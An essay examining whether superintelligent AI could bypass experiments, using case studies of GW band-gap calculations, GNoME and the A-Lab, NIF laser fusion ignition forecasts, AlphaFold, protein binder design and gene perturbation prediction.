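titotal's table follows correctly from his assumptions, but it is a poor guide to what physicists can compute. He assumed that both methods have the same constant factor in front of *N*³ and *N*⁴, which he admits is a simplification. He also assumed that GW has to scale as *N*⁴. The developers of one widely used GW program had already explained in *BerkeleyGW* (2011) that the step with this scaling took less than 10 percent of a typical run, even for hundreds of atoms.

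Other physicists got rid of the *N*⁴ step. *Towards GW Calculations on Thousands of Atoms* (Wilhelm, Golze and colleagues, 2021) describes a version whose computing time grows as *N*² to *N*³, and reports results for carbon ribbons with up to 1,734 atoms. Vlček, Li and colleagues had already gone further in *Swift GW beyond 10,000 electrons using fractured stochastic orbitals* (2018), computing band gaps for systems of more than 10,000 electrons in under 2,000 core-hours. That would take about 16 hours on titotal's 128 cores, compared with the 19,000 years in the table he published five years later.

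The ordinary calculation adds up contributions from every pair of an occupied and an empty electron state, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the system. Vlček's group instead averaged the results from random mixtures of the states. The number of samples they need for a given precision does not grow with the system, much as a pollster needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

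In *StochasticGW-GPU*, Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) moved this method to graphics chips and applied it to a cluster of 10,001 atoms with 35,144 electrons. Each energy level took about 45 minutes on 1,024 chips, and calculating a band gap requires two levels. Small problems no longer need a supercomputer. *Efficient GW band structure calculations using Gaussian basis functions* (2025) reports a complete calculation for a semiconductor a few atoms thick in about 24 hours on a laptop, though the laptop had 192 gigabytes of memory.

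These improvements make the calculations faster but not more accurate. Sampling also adds a random error, about 0.03 eV per level in the calculations by Thomas and colleagues. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. Even infinitely many samples would not remove the errors of the GW approximation itself.

### How accurate the answers are

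Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, compared computed band gaps with measured ones for 94 materials. Two of the best versions of DFT were off by 0.58 and 0.82 eV on average. The most elaborate version of GW was off by 0.30 eV, which is much better but still far from an error of 1 percent. The group tried this version only on crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit, and got results for just 101 of 171, mostly because the others needed too much memory or time. So titotal is right that accuracy takes a lot of computation, and the fast calculations on thousands of atoms use a simpler kind of GW.

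His diamond example is weaker than it looks, because most of the 8 percent error (about 0.44 eV) came from a known omission and not from the difficulty of computing what the electrons do. The 2006 calculations kept the nuclei still, as the paper explains. The nuclei in a crystal vibrate even at absolute zero, and in diamond this narrows the gap by 0.3 eV according to van Schilfgaarde and colleagues, or 0.4 eV in more recent work.

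Großmann and colleagues also left out the vibrations, yet their best method gave a gap of 5.64 eV for diamond, within 3 percent of the measured value. They explain that this was luck, because another error in the method lowers the gap by nearly as much as leaving out the vibrations raises it. The result for diamond alone therefore makes the method look more accurate than it is.

Adding the vibrations used to be impractical, because it means repeating the GW calculation for large pieces of crystal with the atoms slightly out of place. Gong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning GW Quasiparticle Hamiltonians for Many-Body Excited-State Electronic Structure at Scale*, used a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that imitates a slow calculation:

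1. They ran GW on small pieces of crystal with randomly displaced atoms.
2. They trained a neural network to predict, from the positions of the atoms, a table of numbers from which the electron energies follow.
3. They tested the network on pieces eight times as large. Its energies differed from those of the GW-based reference by 0.006 eV for diamond and 0.010 eV for gallium phosphide.
4. They used it on vibrating pieces of diamond with thousands of atoms, at a cost of about 5 processor-hours each, plus some further computing to extract the energies.

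The band gap that Gong and colleagues computed for diamond changed with temperature much as it does in experiments, and much more so than in an earlier DFT calculation. But they tested the network on only two materials. The errors of 0.006 and 0.010 eV are also relative to GW, not to measurements, so even a network that matched GW perfectly would reproduce its mistakes.

Sometimes the measurement is too unreliable to test the calculation. For barium oxide, Großmann and colleagues computed a band gap of 4.07 eV, while their reference data gave 4.8 eV. They then found two older measurements close to 4.1 eV, and a remark in the newer study that its sample had a contaminated surface. For scandium nitride they computed 1.29 eV, while older experiments had given about 0.9 eV. A later experiment, probably on a cleaner sample, gave 1.1 ± 0.1 eV. That uncertainty of about 9 percent is too large to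 tell whether a calculation for this material meets titotal's standard.

But for copper chloride, the same method gives 2.84 eV while experiments give 3.4 eV, and here the method is wrong. Researchers can't tell from a disagreement alone which side is wrong, so Großmann's group had to work it out from existing data, using other measurements and what theorists already knew about the method's weaknesses.

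### Could an AI find a better approximation?

titotal expected readers to object that a superintelligence would simply invent better approximations. He asked how they could possibly be sure, since there is a mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time. He doesn't claim to know where this limit lies, and says there is room for clever but modest improvements.

There must be such a limit, but we can't infer much about it from the amount of computation an exact solution needs. titotal himself mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a number of cities. Computer scientists know no quick way to find the best route in every case, yet a fast algorithm can guarantee a route at most 50 percent longer than the best one (if distances behave as they do on a map). Similarly, the method that needs the 10⁸⁴ numbers for table salt can't be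 used to calculate its band gap, but another method might still get within 1 percent of the right value.

A problem that is hard in the worst case can be easier in the cases people care about. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest possible route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, although the general problem remains hard. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that an efficient way to compute the missing term in DFT exactly, for every possible system, would also solve problems that researchers believe even quantum computers cannot solve efficiently. But their proof relies on electrons in specially designed magnetic fields, and salt or silicon may be much easier.

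Nobody has proved that they are easier. Researchers have struggled for decades to find good approximations for some materials, such as the copper-based superconductors, and a better reasoner might find that there is no good approximation that can be computed quickly.

Machine learning offers some evidence that accuracy can still improve. In 2025 a Microsoft team presented Skala, a neural network that supplies the approximated term in DFT. The team trained it on energies from calculations on small molecules that require much more computation. They reported errors of about 0.04 eV in the energy needed to separate a small molecule into atoms, with roughly the same amount of computation as the simpler kinds of DFT. This doesn't answer titotal's question about band gaps in crystals, but Skala's training data came from computation, not from a laboratory, so the method improved without new experiments.

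The faster versions of GW are another example. Physicists sped up the calculation by many orders of magnitude, mainly by thinking about the mathematics. They needed measured band gaps to check the results' accuracy, but others had recorded most of those long before. An AI good at this kind of mathematics could probably continue the work, though how far it would get is an open question.

### Computational irreducibility

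In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram gives a more general form of titotal's worry. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to go through all its steps. He argues that many natural processes are like this and that no intelligence, however great, can skip the steps. He therefore answers the title's question with a firm no, although he expects AI to help scientists a great deal.

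To illustrate the problem, Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples from a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, and had it continue patterns it hadn't seen. It did well where the pattern was simple but was only roughly right where the pattern was complicated. One modest network's failure doesn't prove that no shortcut exists, and Wolfram admits that further training might have led to new discoveries.

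However, he says that even an irreducible process has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that we can predict with little effort. The 2 percent rule for cooling tea is an example, because it works without following a single molecule. A band gap also summarises the behaviour of a huge number of electrons in a single number. The success of DFT and GW suggests that for many materials the band gap lies in such a pocket, at least to within a few tenths of an electronvolt.

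Irreducibility also doesn't show that experiments are necessary, because a computer can work through a process of a million steps, perhaps faster than nature does. Experiments have the advantage when simulating something takes vastly more resources than measuring it. For example, no computer on Earth could store the exact wavefunction of salt's smallest repeating unit, but a chemist can measure a grain of salt in an afternoon.

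### From a list of crystals to a powder

Chemists looking for new materials often don't need results accurate to within 1 percent, because a rough calculation can rule out most unsuitable candidates. In November 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a very large search of this kind. Their system, GNoME, proposed new crystals, estimated their energies with a neural network and checked the promising ones with density functional theory (DFT). The team then retrained the network on the results. They identified about 380,000 new crystals that they predicted to be stable.

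Calling a crystal "stable" here means only that no mixture of other known crystals with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Suppose a new compound of two metals has an energy of −0.50 eV per atom, and the best mixture of known compounds has −0.46. The new compound is stable by 0.04 eV per atom. If somebody later finds a mixture with −0.52, the compound no longer counts as stable, although the crystal itself hasn't changed.

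Whether a crystal is stable and whether anyone can make it are separate questions. Diamond would fail the stability test because graphite has a lower energy at ordinary pressure, yet diamonds last practically forever. A stable crystal may be very hard to make if its ingredients keep turning into something else first. DeepMind reported that other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals. That is about 0.2 percent of the list, but it isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

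On the same day, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues in Berkeley described the A-Lab, a closed-loop laboratory where software chooses each experiment from the results of the last and machines carry it out. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and took X-ray patterns of the products. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Calculations had predicted that the 58 compounds would be stable, and the team described them as new. If correct, the result would be a remarkable success for both the robots and the predictions.

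Josh Leeman and colleagues disputed the result in 2024. They examined the published X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new material. They argued that the software's analysis of the patterns was often unreliable, and that about two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

The predicted crystals were ordered, meaning that each metal had its own fixed positions. In a disordered crystal, two metals share the same positions at random. The calculations compared energies at absolute zero, but a furnace is hot, and heat favours disorder. If two metals share a set of positions equally, disorder wins when

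*k* *T* ln 2 > Δ*E*,

where *T* is the temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (8.6 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin) and Δ*E* is the energy that order saves per position. If order saves 0.03 eV, disorder wins above about 500 kelvin, or 230 °C. Many of these powders need a furnace far hotter than that, and once they cool, the metal atoms may move too slowly to sort themselves out. So a calculation can be right that the ordered crystal has the lowest energy, while the furnace keeps producing the disordered one.

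The physics of disorder has been known for over a century, so a more careful reasoner could have anticipated this mistake. Leeman's group found it by rereading existing data. Including disorder in the predictions takes a lot of computation, though, because a program has to consider many arrangements of the atoms instead of one. GNoME's calculations also gave every element its own positions, so an unknown share of its 380,000 crystals may have the same problem.

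A crystal that is new, stable and possible to make may still be useless. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at the same time. Many contained rare radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes them impractical for products such as batteries. Usefulness depends on properties that the stability calculation doesn't cover, such as the band gap, the price of the ingredients and whether the material degrades in damp air. An AI could estimate some of these from existing data before anyone makes the material.

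Other properties depend on the particular sample. titotal points out that even if he could solve the Schrödinger equation exactly, he could not state the precise band gap of a given block of silicon. He would also need to know its temperature and pressure, how orderly its crystal structure is, and which impurities it contains. A calculation can predict the effect of each impurity, but somebody has to examine the block to find out which ones are there.

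## Fusion ignition: a simulation corrected by failed shots

The result of a laser fusion shot is harder to predict than the band gap of a block of silicon, whose impurities a chemist can measure beforehand. The fuel capsule is gone within billionths of a second, and tiny flaws in it can decide the result. Kelly wrote on The Technium that no super AI could think about past nuclear fission experiments and then "come up with working nuclear fusion in a day". That claim is easy to accept as worded, because fission splits heavy atomic nuclei while fusion joins light ones. The claim is more interesting if the AI may also study past fusion experiments.

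The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is a good test case. Its physicists knew the relevant laws, had some of the world's fastest computers and committed to a date for achieving ignition.

NIF fires 192 laser beams into a hohlraum, a gold cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The beams heat the inner walls, which give off X-rays that heat the surface of a small round capsule in the middle. The surface flies off, and the recoil drives the rest of the capsule inwards, as exhaust drives a rocket forwards. This squeezes the fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, until nuclei at the centre fuse into helium and release neutrons. If the centre is hot and dense enough, the new helium nuclei heat the surrounding fuel and cause more fusion before the fuel flies apart. The National Research Council's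 *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) defines ignition as a gain above 1, meaning that the fusion energy released exceeds the laser energy put in.

### What the early simulations missed

Livermore's physicists designed the first capsules with the help of simulations, which indicated that the laser was powerful enough for ignition. The laboratory planned to achieve ignition by 30 September 2012 but missed that date, as Laser Focus World's *LASER FUSION* (2013) reported.

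A shot in March 2012 produced 4.2 × 10¹⁴ neutrons, far short of the 10¹⁶ required for that year's milestone, an intermediate step towards ignition. Each fusion reaction releases one neutron and 17.6 million electronvolts, so the shot yielded about 1.2 kilojoules, roughly a thousandth of the laser energy.

The National Research Council's 2013 review found that the capsules had not reached the compression or neutron yields that simulations had predicted, and that nobody understood the discrepancies well. The shells imploded about 10 percent more slowly than calculated. Since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, they carried about 19 percent less energy. The implosions were also more elongated than predicted, and physicists knew they could not reliably calculate how much shell material mixed into the fuel.

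The panel was particularly worried about the laser light. The hot hohlraum fills with plasma, a gas of charged particles, which scattered 10 to 15 percent of the light back and transferred some of the light from one beam to another. Nobody could simulate this from first principles for a whole target, so users of the programs entered the balance of power between the beams by hand. The panel called the treatment of these effects "poorly validated" and possibly "very inadequate". It judged ignition unlikely within the next several years, and ignition took almost ten. The panel made this forecast by comparing existing measurements with the simulations, without new experiments, and the forecast was more accurate than the laboratory's schedule.

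Physicists later worked out much of what had gone wrong in the March 2012 shot. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, reproduce results from a 2016 paper by Daniel Clark and colleagues, who added various imperfections to the simulation:

| What the simulation includes | Neutrons |
|---|---|
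| A perfectly round implosion | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Uneven X-rays only | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| The capsule's support tent only | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| All imperfections, in two dimensions | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| All imperfections, in three dimensions | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Measured in the real shot | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The simulation of a perfect implosion gives about 80 times as many neutrons as the real shot, while the most complete simulation gives only 1.4 times as many. Adding the third dimension alone nearly halves the simulated yield. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) had warned that the computer programs of the time could not adequately simulate the whole process in three dimensions.

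The tent is a thin membrane that holds the capsule in the middle of the hohlraum. According to *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025), an article in the laboratory's magazine, S&TR, scientists had worried about the tent for several years before NIF opened, but in 2007 they lacked the computing power to simulate it. By 2014 they had enough, and the simulations showed that the tent scarred the capsule. Designers changed how the tent held the capsule, and performance improved as predicted. With enough computing power, scientists might have found this problem before the first shot. However, Clark's group knew the measured yield when it ran its simulations, so the good agreement in the table is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

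### Correcting the simulation with real shots

Over the next decade the physicists changed the timing of the laser pulse, replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones and made them larger. In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules (MJ) from about 1.9 MJ of laser light, a gain of 0.7. When the laboratory repeated the shot with the same design, it found that the yield was extremely sensitive to small differences between capsules and between laser pulses.

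A Livermore group that included Brian Spears and Kelli Humbird used these repeats to improve its forecasts. Like weather forecasters, the group ran its model from many starting states to get odds, but it used the real shots to estimate which starting states were likely. As Kustowski and colleagues describe it, the method works like this:

1. Simulate about 30,000 implosions, each with a different combination of eight inputs. These include how uneven the X-rays are, how much shell material mixes into the fuel and when the shock waves arrive.
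2. Train a neural network on the results. This surrogate model quickly predicts the neutron yield, the temperature and other measurable quantities from the eight inputs. The next step needs about a million such predictions, far too many for the simulation itself.
3. For each real shot, work backwards from the measurements to the flaws that probably caused them. Bayes' rule says that P(flaws given measurements) is proportional to P(measurements given flaws) × P(flaws).
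4. Use the August 2021 shot and its repeats to estimate how much the flaws vary from shot to shot, and which of them tend to occur together.
5. Run a few dozen simulations of the new design and adjust the surrogate to fit them. The group might have only two weeks for a forecast, which is not enough time for another 30,000 simulations.
6. Draw many combinations of flaws at random from the estimates in step 4, and feed them to the adjusted surrogate. If the fusion energy exceeds the laser energy in 500 of 1,000 draws, the probability of ignition is 50 percent.

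For the next design, the laboratory raised the laser energy to 2.05 MJ and made the capsule's shell slightly thicker. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* reports that a few days before the shot, the group showed the laboratory's leaders an estimated 50.2 percent chance of ignition, compared with 17.3 percent for the August 2021 design. On 5 December 2022, the shot released 3.15 MJ, about 1.5 times the laser energy.

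The group used the simulation to work out what the flaws from earlier shots would do to a thicker capsule, because averaging the yields of those shots would have been of little use for predicting how the new design would perform. This method assumes that the new capsules have similar flaws to the old ones and that the simulation is right about their effects.

The correction can also mask an error in the physics. Suppose the simulation overestimates yields, and the group explains the shortfall by assuming that the X-rays were more uneven than they really were. For a similar capsule, the two errors roughly cancel. But the extra unevenness would lower the predicted yield less for a design that tolerates uneven X-rays better, so the forecast for that design would be too high.

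### Was the forecast 50 percent or 74?

The group's 2025 paper on its method in *Science* gave the December 2022 design a 74 percent chance of ignition, but this seems to be a recalculation and not the figure that the laboratory's leaders saw. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports that later changes to the model's physics had raised its prediction from 50 to 70 percent. The abstract of a talk at Imperial College London also puts the forecast made a week before the shot at around 50 percent. In 2023 Kustowski and colleagues estimated the chance at 48 percent for the new design and 7 percent for the old one.

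The revised model may well be better, but the December shot is a poor test of it because the group already knew the capsule had ignited.

One success is only modest evidence, even for the original forecast of 50.2 percent. Ignition was 2.9 times as likely under that forecast as it would have been if the new design were no better than the old one, which had a 17.3 percent chance. That is about 1.5 bits of evidence that the design had improved. The result hardly helps to decide between 50 and 74 percent, since ignition is only 1.5 times as likely under the higher figure, and it would have favored a forecast of 99 percent over both.

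The laboratory would need about 75 shots with a 74 percent forecast to measure, to within 10 points, how often such shots ignite. Humbird told Gizmodo that NIF can make only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year, so collecting enough would take about three years, and the physicists would not want to keep the design unchanged for that long. They can pool forecasts for different designs, but then a method that overestimates the chance of ignition for one kind of capsule and underestimates it for another might look accurate overall.

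The yield was also within the range the group had projected, which was two to three times the 2021 record, or about 2.7 to 4 MJ. Spears recalled that it fell towards the upper end of the model's 50 percent probability range. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory quoted Humbird as saying that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model".

### Later shots

Kustowski and colleagues compared their forecasts with later shots at 2.05 MJ. In their slides from November 2023, they wrote that these shots "validated the predictions", but in their abstract for the same talk, they wrote that later experiments "begin to form a validation set". The abstract seems more accurate, because NIF makes only about ten full-scale shots with deuterium and tritium fuel a year. If the model is well calibrated, about half of the results should fall outside its 50 percent region, so a record with every result inside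 it would suggest poor calibration.

The slides also give forecasts for three candidate designs, with chances of ignition between 74 and 93 percent. For one of them, the middle half of the predicted yields runs from 2.8 to 7.3 MJ, so even after the correction, the group expected a 50 percent chance that the yield would fall outside this wide range.

NIF's results since then support the forecast that ignition would become more common. TechSpot reports that the yield reached 3.88 MJ in July 2023, and AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) reports that it reached 5.2 MJ in 2024. In April 2025 a shot released 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser energy, a gain of just over 4. Some shots still fall short, and Humbird mentions getting 1 MJ when the team had hoped for 2.

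The 8.6 MJ shot also shows why the model needs new data whenever manufacturers improve the capsules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) explains that the shot repeated a design that had previously yielded 5 MJ, and credits the higher yield to a better target and better delivery of the laser energy. A model whose estimates of flaws came from the 2021 capsules would probably have underestimated how well such a good capsule would perform.

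### How much could better reasoning have saved?

The tent is the best example of an avoidable failure, because scientists suspected the problem and mainly lacked the computing power to check. The scattering of laser light would have been harder to solve by reasoning alone. The National Research Council's panel wrote in 2013 that neither theory nor simulation was good enough to control the scattering in advance, and that experiments remained essential. A better reasoner might have improved the theory, but there was little data on what happened inside the hohlraum, because instruments could easily measure only the light that came back out.

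Some of the progress also came from better hardware. In a 2026 review summarised by AIP, John Lindl and colleagues credit better modelling and measurements, but also better capsules and an increase in laser energy from 1.9 to 2.2 MJ. A very intelligent AI could have recommended better capsules and a stronger laser in 2012, but people would still have had to build them.

Kelly is therefore right that nobody could have done it in a day. The group's statistical analysis took over 30 million processor-hours, which a machine with a million processors could finish in about 30 hours, but the shots that supplied the data took years. Kelly's critics also have some support, because the method produced a useful forecast from a few shots that had failed to ignite. If its forecasts prove reliable, the laboratory can skip designs that are unlikely to ignite and use its shots to test better ones.

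The United States uses a similar combination of simulation and experiment to maintain its nuclear weapons, which it has not tested explosively since 1992. A National Academies report describes the aim as predicting how ageing affects the safety and performance of existing weapons. Before simulation replaced explosive tests, the country had carried out more than a thousand of them, which gave scientists a large record to check their programs against. Non-nuclear experiments continue, and NIF conducts hundreds of experiments each year, mainly to help maintain the arsenal. Simulating these weapons is easier than predicting how something entirely new will behave, because the questions mostly concern small changes in weapons that are already well understood.

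Kelly may have meant a power plant by "working nuclear fusion", and that is still a long way off. The laser drew about 300 MJ from the grid to produce the 3.15 MJ of December 2022 (Rao, *How a US lab created energy with fusion*). NIF also damages its own optics, which led to a temporary limit on the laser energy, as its director reported in February 2026 (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). An earlier Livermore plan for a power plant called for about a million targets a day. Such a plant would ignite more capsules in a few seconds than NIF attempts in a year, so data would no longer be scarce. Spears hopes that software could then use each result to adjust the next shot within milliseconds, but a laser that can fire that often must be built first.

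## Proteins and cells: models learned from past experiments

Livermore's physicists had a detailed simulation of an implosion but only a few shots to check it against. Biologists trying to predict protein shapes had plenty of data, because laboratories had measured about 170,000 structures by 2020, but simulating folding atom by atom takes too much computing for all but small, fast-folding proteins. Google DeepMind trained a neural network called AlphaFold on the measured structures, and it now predicts many structures well without simulating the folding. Other groups are trying to do something similar for whole cells, with much less success so far.

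### What AlphaFold learned from

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from DNA. Measuring the shape is much harder. The most common method, X-ray crystallography, requires a crystal of the protein, and growing one can take months or fail. Since 1971 researchers have deposited the structures they measure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. At a common estimate of $100,000 each, the 170,000 structures cost about $17 billion.

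Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, presented the version that made the system famous, AlphaFold 2. It works roughly like this:

1. Search databases for related proteins, often from other species, and line up their sequences.
2. Use the patterns in these sequences to estimate which parts of the chain lie close together, and revise the estimates until they are consistent. If A is next to B and B is next to C, then A can't be far from C.
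3. Turn the estimates into a position for every atom.
4. Feed the result back in a few times to refine it, and give each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

The related sequences help because, as *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains, amino acids that touch tend to mutate together. Suppose positions 20 and 75 touch. In half of the related proteins, position 20 has a positive charge and position 75 a negative one, and in the other half it is the other way round. Each position alone looks like a coin flip, but either one reveals the other. The information they share is

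*I* = Σ *p*(*a*,*b*) log₂ [*p*(*a*,*b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))] = 2 × 0.5 × log₂ (0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit,

where *p*(*a*,*b*) is the share of proteins with charge *a* at position 20 and charge *b* at position 75. If the two positions varied independently, they would share 0 bits. The sequences are observations, since nobody intervened, but natural selection had in effect tested each protein and removed those that didn't work. With fewer than about 30 related sequences, AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops noticeably.

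Both sides of the dispute can cite AlphaFold as evidence. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that after decades of work, experimentally determined structures covered only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold then predicted structures for nearly all human proteins, and later for 200 million proteins from all kinds of organisms, more than a thousand for every one in the archive of experimental structures. But the cell biologist Rothman (2023) points out in *Starting at Go* that AlphaFold was "built on decades of experimental protein structure determination".

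Kelly's premise that the data are missing was true of this problem in 1971 but false by 2020, and perhaps much earlier. When Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues trained a copy of AlphaFold 2 on random parts of the Protein Data Bank, about 10,000 protein chains were enough to get it most of the way to full accuracy. The archive had that many structures around 1999. This suggests that a shortage of structures was not the main obstacle for much of the next two decades. It doesn't prove that a cleverer biologist could have solved the problem 20 years sooner, because nobody in 1999 had the computers or neural networks to use those structures, and the databases of related sequences were far smaller.

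### How good the predictions are

A crystallographer measures a crystal to map where its electrons are, then fits a model of the atoms to the map. The model can contain mistakes, so a disagreement with AlphaFold might be the crystallographer's error. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, therefore compared 102 predictions directly with the maps. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions scored 0.56 on average and the crystallographers' models 0.86. Some predictions were right in detail but slightly bent overall, and correcting the bend raised their average to 0.67.

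They also measured how far the atoms along the protein's backbone were from their positions in the crystallographers' models. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart.

| AlphaFold's confidence score | Typical (median) error | Share of atoms off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
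| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The measurements themselves vary by the amount in the last row, because a protein changes shape slightly when it is packed differently. Even AlphaFold's most confident predictions are off by about twice that much. The confidence score is still very useful for identifying which parts of a prediction most need checking.

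Errors of this size hardly matter to someone comparing distantly related proteins, but they can mislead someone fitting a drug into a pocket on a protein's surface. In the parts predicted with at least moderate confidence, 7 percent of the side chains (the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone) were clearly incompatible with the maps, compared with 2 percent for the same protein in another crystal. The predictions were wrong just as often for the amino acids that the original papers singled out for discussion.

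The sample was also fairly easy. AlphaFold gave very high confidence scores to 86 percent of the amino acids in it, but to only about 36 percent of those in human proteins, many of which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 also did not account for drugs, metal ions and other molecules that change a protein's shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, includes many of them.

Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses, and crystallographers already use them that way. X-ray detectors record how bright the scattered rays are but lose their phase (how the waves line up), which researchers need to compute the map. Researchers can recover the phase from a good guess at the structure. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions have worked as that guess even where every known structure had failed. In such cases, researchers can avoid the extra experiments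 for recovering the phase, but they still have to grow the crystal.

### Fewer tests per working design

Biologists also use these models to design proteins that don't exist in nature. A common goal is a binder, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. If *p* is the base rate, the share of designs that would bind, a laboratory has to test 1/*p* designs on average to find one that works.

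In 2022 Longxing Cao, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington tested between 15,000 and 100,000 protein designs for each of 12 targets, and fewer than 1 percent bound their target. A year later Baker's laboratory introduced RFdiffusion, a neural network that generates protein shapes. The laboratory tested about 95 designs for each of five targets and reported that 19 percent bound. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported an average success rate of 46 percent for BindCraft, which adjusts a protein's sequence until AlphaFold predicts that it will bind. The rate ranged from 10 to 100 percent depending on the target.

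So in favourable cases, the number of tests per success has fallen from hundreds or thousands to between two and ten. But these figures come from the developers, who chose different targets and different standards for what counts as binding.

An average also hides how much depends on the target. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery tried up to 20 antibody designs on each of 52 targets. It reported that about 16 percent of the designs bound, and that half of the targets had at least one binder. If every design had the same 16 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be

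1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 97 percent.

The real figure was 50 percent, so the successes must have been concentrated on some of the targets. For the others, testing another 20 designs from the same program might not help much.

Independent tests are rarer. One is the AIntibody competition, whose results appeared in *Nature Biotechnology* in August 2026. Its organisers made and measured 511 antibodies from 29 organisations under identical conditions. Aureka (2026), which won the main task, says its best antibody bound about 2,000 times as tightly as the one it started from. But the target was part of the coronavirus's spike protein, one of the most studied proteins, and contestants received laboratory data on the antibody they had to improve. The result shows that AI can make good use of plentiful existing data, which is easier than designing a binder for an unfamiliar target.

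### Predicting how a cell responds

A cell makes RNA copies of its active genes, so biologists can measure each gene's activity by counting the copies. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, they switch genes off or turn them up, then count the RNA in thousands of single cells. Perturbation prediction is an attempt to replace this experiment with a model. Given a type of cell and a gene to switch off, the model must predict how the activity of all the other genes will change.

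Several groups have built foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data and then adapted to a particular use, for such tasks. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five of these models and two other neural networks against deliberately simple methods.

Their first test used an experiment on a line of leukaemia cells, in which other researchers had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the other half. The crude method simply added the effects of the single genes:

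prediction for A and B = (activity with A) + (activity with B) − (activity with neither),

where activity is on a logarithmic scale. If turning up A doubles the activity of some gene and turning up B quadruples it, the method predicts that both together will raise it eightfold. It never sees any data on pairs. All seven neural networks made substantially larger errors, averaged over the 1,000 most active genes.

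A method that only adds two genes' separate effects cannot predict the cases where their combined effect differs from that sum. Ahlmann-Eltze's group found 5,035 such cases among 124,000 possibilities, about 4 percent. A better understanding of the cell should make these cases easier to predict, but none of the networks identified them more reliably than a method that always predicts no change.

The second test used three more datasets and measured how well the models predicted the effects of switching off genes that had not been switched off in their training data. None of the networks consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a baseline that predicted the average training response for every gene. The best method was a linear model trained on Perturb-seq experiments in a different cell line. Pretraining on measurements of millions of undisturbed cells helped only a little.

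This fits the difference between observation and experiment. If genes X and Y are usually active together, X may drive Y, Y may drive X, or a third gene may drive both. Switching off X would lower Y only in the first case. Recording more undisturbed cells will often leave all three explanations possible, however clever the analyst, while a single experiment could rule some out.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, from two cell lines, but they invited the developers of each model to check their code. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found a simple method that beat the leading networks. *Systema* found that plain averages did about as well as three established networks on ten datasets.

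### Is the test unfair, or is there too little data?

Defenders of the neural networks have two main replies. One is that the tests measure the wrong thing. Suppose that switching off any gene causes the same stress response in 90 genes and a distinctive change in 10 others. Predicting the average response is then correct for 90 of the 100 genes, but it is useless for choosing a drug target because the prediction is the same whichever gene is switched off. A model could make larger errors overall and still be better at distinguishing the effects of switching off different genes. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites several newer comparisons in which foundation models do better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

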